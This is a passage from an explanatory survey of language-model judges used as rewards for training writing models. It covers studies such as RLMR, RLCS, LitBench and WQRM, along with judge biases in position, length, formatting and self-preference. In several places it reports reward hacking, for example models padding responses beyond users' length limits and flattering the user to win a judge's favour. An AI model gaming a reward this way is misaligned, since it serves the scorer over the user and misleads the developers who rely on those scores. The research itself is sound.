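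Liao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, trained four models with 8 to 72 billion weights, using 8,739 writing requests based on real ones. The 32-billion-weight model allows the fullest comparison:

| Reward used in training | WritingBench score | WriteEval win rate | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 83.36% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 80.41% |
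| Checklist only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 86.65% |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as word counts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the WritingBench texts against criteria written for each prompt. For WriteEval, Claude Opus 4 compared each text with the answer that human experts had chosen as the best from six leading models. The WriteEval win rates are low because those answers were strong.

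Training on quality alone improved the judged quality of the writing but made the model worse at following instructions. It also produced the highest reward-model scores during training, while the average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward model kept giving higher scores to longer texts, and texts that long often exceeded the user's limits. Training on the checklist alone made the writing worse than the original model's.

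RLMR beat the simple average on both writing tests for all four models. But on a test of complex instructions, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored lower with RLMR (52.35%) than with the simple average (53.91%).

### Whether people preferred the results

Gains measured by a language model should be treated with some caution, because the reward and the test may favor the same qualities. Liao and colleagues therefore also had people compare texts written for 200 of the WriteEval prompts. RLMR won 45.5% of the comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5% of those with the simple average. People could also declare a tie, so RLMR could win less than half the comparisons and still be ahead. The paper's abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which matches the 45.5% result if every comparison RLMR didn't win is counted as half a win. The outright win rates are a better guide, and they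 suggest a smaller advantage over the simple average than over training on quality alone.

For longer fiction, the most direct human evidence comes from Li and colleagues at Alibaba, who built a system called RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling). They started with a 72-billion-weight Qwen model already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, then fine-tuned it on around 5,000 passages from published novels, each up to 2,000 characters long. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models had derived a background, an outline and character profiles from each passage, and the Qwen model learned to write the passage from these. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on their judge's verdicts.

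People compared the resulting stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. RLCS won 72.4% of the comparisons with its version from before reinforcement learning and lost 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 59.1% and lost 25.4%. The comparison with the earlier version better measures what the judge's rewards added, because both models had learned from the same novels, while Gemini had no specialised training in writing passages from an outline. Since the prompts supplied the outline, the test provides little evidence about whether the model got better at inventing plots.

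Li and colleagues also trained a version the same way, but with a conventional reward model instead of the reasoning judge. People preferred the version trained on the judge's verdicts 62.7% of the time. However, the reward model was a weak competitor, matching professional screenwriters' choices on only 54.1% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The result supports using a more accurate source of reward, but it doesn't show whether the judge's written reasoning made the difference.

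The results were closer in a study of much shorter texts. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car. They collected 4,000 requests from the internet and used 80% of them for training. A language model judged each greeting and gave a reward of 1 if it was good and 0 if it was bad.

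The researchers set up a contest between models to improve the judge's instructions. One model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and another tried to identify them. Whenever the second model made a mistake, a third diagnosed the cause and suggested a correction. The researchers compared this judge with a conventional reward model fitted to the preferences of a group of models that argued for and against each greeting.

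Trained human evaluators rated the greetings on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. These are the shares they found acceptable:

| Training | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Imitation of examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Imitation, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Judge's rewards only | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation alone. Reinforcement learning added about five or six percentage points, and the difference between the judge and the reward model was around one point or less. The judge's more practical advantage was that it worked without the imitation stage, while training with the reward model failed to converge without it. Wei and colleagues got slightly worse results from combining imitation with the judge's rewards than from using the judge alone.

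The pass mark was an average of 2 on a scale from 1 to 3, so these figures show how often the model wrote an acceptable greeting, not how often it wrote a memorable one. The reward has the same limit. When seven greetings in a group of eight pass, each gets an advantage of only 0.38, while the failure gets −2.65, so the model mostly learns to avoid whatever went wrong in the eighth. When all eight pass, the model learns nothing from the group, even if one greeting is much better than the rest.

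People judged both the stories and the greetings to be better after reinforcement learning than before it. The RLMR study only compared models trained on different rewards with each other. In all three studies, people judged one text or one pair of texts at a time, so a model could do well even if it used the same device in every piece.

### What AI companies disclose

Several Chinese companies have described how they use judges to train general-purpose models. In 2025, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 partly on the model's judgments of its own writing. For creative writing and other tasks without an answer key, K2 wrote several responses to a prompt, and a version of K2 compared them in pairs and ranked them. Moonshot had first fine-tuned this judge on preference data.

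The judge used three kinds of rubric. The first covered general values, such as clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. The second targeted known exploits by forbidding a response to open with praise for the user or the question, or to explain why it was a good response. The third, written by Moonshot's staff, covered particular kinds of request.

Moonshot kept training the judge during reinforcement learning, using K2's attempts at tasks with checkable answers. The company reasons that learning from objective results will also make the judge more reliable on subjective tasks. The judge can learn from mathematics and code that a confident argument was wrong, but it is less clear what it can learn from them about judging a story's ending.

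Moonshot warned that the rules against exploits could favour responses that sound confident even when the question is uncertain, because the judge often penalised disclaimers and hedging. A novelist who asked whether to cut a chapter might get a firm answer even though the decision depends on the rest of the book.

K2 had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, compared with 54.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning. In July 2025, K2 also ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard based on users' votes, though those votes covered every kind of request. Neither result isolates the effect of self-judging, because Moonshot also changed many other parts of the training.

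DeepSeek's V4 also judges its own outputs, but StepFun trains a separate judge and checks the judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. During the judge's training, another model reduces the reward when the judge picks the right response for a bad reason. In a short experiment, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. StepFun also gives no reward to responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent use of languages, so good prose can't compensate for those faults.

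*Step 3.5 Flash* describes a judge that grades research reports by marking each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. The "partly satisfied" verdict often differed from experts' judgments, so the developers converted all three verdicts into a yes-or-no reward. They report that the model then learned faster and moved closer to the experts' preferences.

Other developers mix judges with rule-based checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a reward between 5 and 25. Some tasks also have a program that checks the prediction and gives either 0 or 25. The developers combine the judge's rewards and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1, and credit the program with limiting reward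 hacking. A program can check predictions of a computer's output, but for a story it could check only things like length and format.

*GLM-5* covers writing directly, along with role-playing and translation. Z.ai combines rules, conventional reward models and judges because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but apply to few qualities. Reward models give steady scores and train efficiently, but the model being trained can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Judges are harder to exploit this way, according to Z.ai, but their scores vary more. In a group of four stories, that variation could change which one the algorithm reinforces.

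Z.ai also adds responses by expert human writers as examples of style and quality. It found that training only on text written by models tends to produce prose that readers recognise as a model's, often wordy and formulaic.

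## How well judges agree with human readers

When StepFun or Z.ai trains a model on a judge's scores, it uses the judge in place of human readers. Researchers test how well the judge agrees with people by giving both the same texts and comparing their verdicts. The result depends heavily on how the researchers measure agreement and which people they ask.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, or exact match, which is the share of cases where the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can be high even when the judge has no useful skill. Suppose a reader finds 90 of 100 stories good enough to publish. The judge rejects 10 stories, all of which the reader liked. The two still agree on 80 of the 100, even though the judge accepted all 10 stories that the reader thought weren't good enough.

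Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters who each accept 90% of stories at random will both accept a story 81% of the time and both reject it 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. The judge and the reader agreed on 80% of stories, so the judge's kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. If they had each accepted half the stories, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

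Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction. It also handles more than two raters and ordered scales, where a one-point difference should count for less than a five-point difference. Weighted versions of kappa also count small differences less than large ones.

Test–retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same texts again. A judge used in training needs it, because a reward that changes at random from one reading to the next is a poor guide. But reliability isn't enough, since a judge that always picks the first of two stories will agree with itself perfectly when they are shown again in the same order.

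### Agreement on chatbot replies

The best-known early result comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues using MT-Bench, in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of chatbot replies. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs, while people agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

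Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. These are six of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Test–retest reliability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) |
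|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was between 79% and 85% for all 21 judges, while their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if the three verdicts (first better, second better or tie) were equally common. Much of the gap probably comes from pairs that people considered tied, which the raw figures exclude and the kappas appear to include. Those ties would still matter for training, because a judge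 that picks a winner where readers see no difference rewards something readers don't care about.

Very different judges also get similar results on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A developer who chose a judge by its MT-Bench result alone could easily pick one that often misses factual or logical errors.

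The last two columns show why a repeated verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right. The position-bias figure is how far the first reply's win rate is from 0.5 when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study but also the worst position bias. Its figure of 0.192 means that replies in one position won about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, swapping the order changed its verdict on 37% of items. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same combination in a milder form, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent and had almost no position bias.

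Norman and colleagues turned off or limited extended reasoning in the models that have it, and the newest judges they tested date from March 2026. Newer judges that reason at length may do better.

### Reddit readers and LitBench

Few MT-Bench questions ask for fiction. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Each comparison has two stories, and the one with more votes counts as better.

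To remove the most obvious distortions, the researchers kept only stories with at least 10 votes and dropped pairs whose vote counts were within 25% of each other. The winner also had to be the later post, so it couldn't win just because readers had more time to find it. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length didn't predict the result. This left 2,480 comparisons for testing and 43,827 older ones for training.

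Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without fine-tuning, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1 and 58% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Two models much smaller than Claude reached 78% after fine-tuning on the training pairs. One was a conventional reward model, and the other was a judge that outputs only the winner. A judge trained to write out its reasoning before choosing reached only 72%. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between prompted and fine-tuned judges may have changed.

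Fein and colleagues then tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they chose the story the reward model had picked as best 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues reported in the 2025 preprint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task. The best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart, so 56.4% is a weak result, unless the crowd workers disagreed a lot among themselves.

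One objection to LitBench is that Reddit votes measure popularity rather than quality. The researchers acknowledge that humour, posting time and the author's reputation all affect votes, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. They also read 50 pairs themselves and found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline, so a quiet story might well lose to a good joke.

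Fein and colleagues built a simple model that used only features of the text, such as a narrator's introspection or warm family relationships. It predicted 61.2% of the winners in the Reddit votes. So the votes depend partly on the writing, but a model could predict them just by learning what Reddit users enjoy. A better check is whether a judge trained on these votes also agrees with expert readers.

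### Professional writers and the Writing Quality Reward Model

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a judge, the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), on writers' edits instead of votes. A language model wrote 1,000 short passages, and trained writers revised them to remove clichés, overwrought description and other faults. The researchers treated the revised version as better, and each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10.

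They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. Fein and colleagues later ran their Reddit-trained reward model on the same datasets. The table gives the share of comparisons each model got right, alongside two general-purpose OpenAI models used as judges:

| Dataset | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o | Reddit-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published authors v AI imitations | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 50.2% |
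| Human and AI stories ranked by experts | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| AI passages before and after editing | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 47.8% |
| Award-winning authors v student imitations | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 66.8% |
| Chatbot writing ranked by crowd votes | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 53.1% |

WQRM's ten-point lead over o3 comes largely from the first dataset, where GPT-4o preferred the AI imitation to the *New Yorker* author in more than nine out of ten pairs. A commercial detector of AI-written text also scored 100% on that dataset, so WQRM may have done well there by recognising AI text. Without that dataset, WQRM averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. WQRM was also close to chance on crowd votes, as one would expect if crowds and trained writers want different things.

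The Reddit-trained model was near chance on every dataset except the one containing only human writing. This weakens the case for using Reddit votes to judge AI fiction. It doesn't prove that Reddit readers and experts have opposite tastes, though, because the model learned only from human stories and may have handled AI text badly.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM with nine experienced writers recruited through leading creative-writing programmes in the United States. They started with 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. A fine-tuned model produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers picked the one with the highest WQRM score. Three writers then ranked the draft, the top-scoring revision and a randomly chosen revision without knowing which was which.

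WQRM's choice had the best average rank, at 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with WQRM 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when its two scores were more than a point apart. When the scores were within half a point, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time. Many of the score differences within a GRPO group may be this small.

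### How far readers agree with one another

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, without being a better reader than they are. Suppose that in every pair of stories, 70% of readers prefer one and 30% prefer the other. Two readers chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random reader 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge can reach.

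The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for any group of readers. If the kappa between readers is k, and readers choose the first and second story about equally often, a judge can agree with a random reader at most

(1 + √k) / 2

of the time. In the example, k is 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.7. The ceiling is lower if some pairs divide readers more than others.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) provides values of k for literary writing. In the study, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts. Kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and only 0.08 among the general readers. By the formula, a judge could agree with a trained reader at most 82% of the time and with a general reader at most 64%. If the crowd workers who compared LitBench's new stories were like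 these general readers, the reward model's 56.4% should be compared with a maximum of about 64%.

When the AI models had only been given a prompt, with no special training on an author's work, trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers preferred the AI's. No judge can satisfy both groups, so a developer has to decide whose taste the judge should represent. Averaging the two groups' votes would mostly hide that decision. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that even experts continue to disagree with each other and that their disagreement is worth studying, whereas many projects treat it as noise to remove.

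People may sometimes disagree because they give different weight to qualities they all notice. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people assessed 21 pairs of responses that the researchers picked because people disagreed about them. They agreed on the overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. Two readers might agree that the deckhand's story has the better prose and the missed-boat story the better plot, yet choose different winners. A rubric with adjustable weights could represent both readers. But the 92.8% is raw agreement, and attributes that are easy to agree on can inflate the average. When language-model judges in the same study chose different winners, they agreed about harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

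The gap between how well judges agree with people and how well people agree with each other is widest on subjective questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how five model judges and three people judged answers to questions about culture. For overall task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. For two criteria that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high.

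Judges can agree with one another without agreeing well with human readers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive language-model judges and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without text. On essays by people learning English, the four judges had an average weighted kappa of 0.38 with one another but only 0.18 with the human scores. Individual human raters had a kappa of 0.50 with the average of the other raters. The judges did better on dialogue, where they matched the human scores about as well as a single human rater did. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent.

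### Evidence from patent drafting

Professional documents might be easier to judge than fiction because specialists share training and standards. *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (2026) had a licensed patent attorney and an experienced trainee assess patent claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.65 for legality to 0.79 for completeness. This gives a model judge more consistent ratings to match than general readers' opinions of fiction do.

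Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, compared a language-model judge with one patent attorney on 22 full drafts. The judge scored each draft five times, from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the researchers averaged the scores. A correlation of 1 means the judge's and attorney's scores rise and fall together, and 0 means they show no such pattern.

| Criterion | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average score minus the attorney's |
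|---|---|---|
| Quality of the figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Strength of the technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Ability to withstand examination | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation looks good, but the correlations on legally important criteria are near zero. For the claims, this may be partly because the drafts hardly differed, since the judge's scores were on average only 0.32 points from the attorney's. For the ability to withstand examination, the judge was consistently generous, and its scores gave almost no information about which drafts the attorney preferred. With only one attorney, it's also hard to separate the judge's errors from the attorney's own preferences.

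Scoring every draft 1.85 points higher than the attorney does would not harm GRPO training. But if a judge's scores don't distinguish drafts that will withstand examination from those that won't, they give training no useful signal on that criterion, even if their average matches the attorney's.

Koike-Akino and colleagues also had an AI system revise its drafts using the judge's criticism. Over four rounds, the judge's average score for the system's fastest setting rose from 5.43 to 6.71, compared with 6.33 when the system revised without criticism. The same judge supplied both the criticism and the scores, and the researchers warn that the increase doesn't establish an improvement by an attorney's standards.

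### Why test accuracy doesn't make a judge safe for training

An agreement figure describes a judge's performance on texts collected in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that error rates measured on one set of texts apply to another only if the judge behaves the same way on both. Reinforcement learning changes the length and style of a model's writing, and either change can make the judge behave differently.

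Suppose a judge picks the better of two stories unless exactly one of them ends with the sound of a ferry's horn, in which case it picks that one. In a test set, 2% of pairs have exactly one such story, and the judge is wrong in about half of those pairs, so its accuracy is about 99%. If training then teaches the model to end 60% of its stories this way, exactly one story has the ending in 48% of pairs. The same judge is still wrong in about half of those, so its accuracy falls to about 76%.

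Test pairs can also be easier to judge than the comparisons made in training. Many benchmarks compare texts from different models or writers, while GRPO compares several attempts by the same model. GPT-4's 70% agreement with human readers on evenly matched chatbots may therefore be a better guide to how well a judge would agree with readers during training than its overall 85%.

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless in training, a few help, and others make the model worse. Measures that gave more weight to harmful errors usually predicted a trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the relationship was still sometimes weak.

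*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a reward model needs high benchmark accuracy for good RLHF training, but that high accuracy is not enough. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its score on the original RewardBench. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same model against two judges with similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one model kept improving on independent tests while the other's performance collapsed.

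## Biases that recur across judges

A judge's accuracy shows how often it is wrong but not what its mistakes have in common. To test for a particular bias, researchers usually build pairs of texts that are equally good but differ in one respect, such as length. A judge without that bias should call most pairs a tie or, if it has to choose, pick each version about half the time.

In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges this way and let them declare ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version it might favour, minus the share in which it picks the other. A judge that picks the longer text in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter in 8, with 12 ties, scores (30 − 8) / 50 = 0.44. A negative score means the judge picks the shorter text more often.

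| Judge | Longer text | Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a better guide to which biases to test for than to how large those biases are in the newest judges.

### Position

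Soumik tested for position bias by showing each judge the same response twice, and no judge's bias score exceeded 0.04. But identical texts are easy to recognise as a tie, so the test could miss a bias that appears when the texts differ. Norman and colleagues used pairs of different replies and found a large bias in Qwen 3 8B. *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (Couch, 2025) also reports substantial position bias in all three models.

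The cause is unclear. Soumik suggests that better instruction tuning has reduced the bias since the early studies. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small models through training and found that display order swayed the trained judges more than the untrained ones.

The usual correction for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. Soumik kept a verdict if both orders agreed and otherwise recorded a tie. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% and the other four judges' agreement by 3 points or less. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it made all five judges less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0%. A tie is never the right answer on those pairs, so every verdict that changed with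 the order counted as a mistake.

Averaging the judge's probabilities avoids that problem. If the judge gives the deckhand's story a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65, and the story still wins.

### Length and formatting

To isolate the effect of length, Soumik had a model expand responses to about 2.8 times their original length without adding new facts. Three of the five judges clearly preferred the padded versions. Across 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter text only six more times than the longer one, which may be chance. In a second test, the judges compared a complete response with the same response cut to about 40% of its length. Every judge preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise missing content.

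A judge's bias score can be low even when the bias has large effects on individual verdicts. GPT-4o's length score was close to zero in Soumik's test, but changing the length of answers reversed its choice 36.6% of the time in research by Microsoft and Yonsei University, described in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). Both results can be right, because a judge that favours longer texts in some pairs and shorter ones in others has an average score near zero.

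Judges may favour length because it is often a sign of quality. Longer answers tend to cover more, and longer stories won more often in the Reddit votes behind LitBench. A judge trained on human preferences could easily reward length even when the extra text is padding.

Developers can compare texts of similar length, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it. If doubling a story's length usually raises a judge's probability of choosing it by 6 percentage points, they subtract 6 points from the probability for a story twice as long as the other. The adjustment is approximate, since it also penalises a story that is longer because it has a fuller plot. None of Soumik's prompting methods reduced length bias in every judge.

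Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Removing the formatting before judging is more reliable. This does little harm to a story but could make a technical answer harder to read.

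### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text, or text from its model family, above equally good text by others. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own outputs and to those of related models.

Self-preference is harder to isolate than length bias because researchers can't change who wrote a text and leave everything else the same. A judge may also prefer its own text because that text is better. *Manipulating self preference in LLMs* therefore distinguishes a justified preference from a disproportionate one, where weaker text wins because of its source.

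Suppose models A and B each write a story for 100 prompts, and A, acting as the judge, prefers its own story 70 times. That alone is not evidence of favouritism, because A's stories may be better. If human readers prefer A's story 60 times, a gap of 10 prompts remains to be explained. A could produce this gap without any special preference for its own work if it favours short sentences in anyone's story and often writes them itself.

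Soumik's first set of test pairs contained only answers by Gemini and Claude, so it couldn't measure self-preference in GPT-4o or Llama. Soumik then added 100 pairs that covered every judge's family, but warns that apparent self-preference could still reflect differences in the answers' accuracy or completeness. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) accepts that quality may explain part of the earlier findings, though not all.

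*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce judges' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it.

Self-preference has several plausible causes. One is self-recognition. *Manipulating self preference in LLMs* cites evidence that models better at identifying their own writing favour it more. Self-preference could also arise without recognition. A contributor to the forum discussion of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that a judge has to work out its own answer to a question before it can assess someone else's. Two copies of a model tend to reach the same answer, even when it is wrong, so the judge is more likely to mark its copy correct.

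A November 2026 experiment suggests that judges may show little favouritism when scoring fiction. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared the scores that models trained to have different characters (dispositions and values) gave the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own family. A judge's character could therefore affect training even without such favouritism, provided it changes how the stories rank against one another.

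The usual correction for a judge's preference for its own writing is to use a judge from another model family. This matters most when a developer compares different models, as on a leaderboard. In a GRPO group, one model writes all the stories, so a fixed bonus for its work would cancel out. A preference for particular features of the model's writing would still affect training, because some stories have more of those features than others.

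### Familiar wording

One such feature is predictability. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0. The average surprisal over a whole story measures how predictable its wording is to the model.

Earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, which Nik Khah and Bahreini cite, found that judges give higher scores than people do to text that the judges can easily predict. On this account, much apparent self-preference is a preference for familiar wording, whoever wrote it, and the text most familiar to a model is usually its own.

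The training that turns a raw model into an assistant also makes its writing more predictable. If that training also makes the model favor predictable writing when judging, original stories would be at a disadvantage. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of models with 7 billion weights, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and estimated the effect of predictability on the judgments with length held fixed.

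Training changed the models' writing a good deal. Measured with a raw model from the other family, stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those by the raw OLMo-2 model. For Zephyr, the drop was about 24% to 25%.

The models hardly changed as judges. When the prompt asked which story was better, the estimated increase in preference for the more predictable story was under one percentage point for every trained judge. The estimates are somewhat uncertain because they come from ten prompts, but the researchers put the upper limit at 2.7 points for an average pair.

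This is consistent with the earlier finding about familiar text, because Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much later training adds to a preference, and a model could already have one after pretraining. The raw OLMo-2 judge slightly preferred predictable stories, by about 2 points on an average pair, but the raw Zephyr judge did not. Much larger judges may also behave differently.

The study found a more serious problem with the word "creative". As a basic check, the researchers paired stories with copies whose words were shuffled. Every judge reliably preferred the real story when asked which was better, but every trained judge failed the check when asked which was more creative. One of the Zephyr judges chose the shuffled version 87% of the time. A developer who used these judges to reward creativity could have rewarded incoherent text.

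Switching to a judge from another model family may only partly correct a preference for familiar wording. Stories that were familiar to one family's trained model tended to be familiar to the other's, with correlations of 0.68 for the OLMo-2 stories and 0.80 for the Zephyr stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini attribute much of this overlap to a shared chatbot style.

### Whether judges overrate machine prose

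If judges from different companies all favour that style, they may rate machine prose above better human writing. GPT-4o did so when it rated AI imitations above the work of *New Yorker* authors. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal for literature reviews, which summarise and organise the research on a topic. In that study, 105 experts with experience writing AI papers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew, making about 3,000 judgments.

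The experts ranked human drafts first. On a scale like chess Elo ratings, the human drafts scored 1,669 for overall usefulness and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 1,449. When a comparison between a human draft and an AI draft had a clear winner, the AI draft won 23% of the time (208 of 904).

The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with a minimal prompt. Its verdicts gave GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490 and the human drafts 310, which put the human drafts eighth out of ten. The ranking is more informative than the gap between ratings, because a judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time spreads the ratings much further apart than a group of people with mixed opinions does.

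| Criterion | Judge and experts | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

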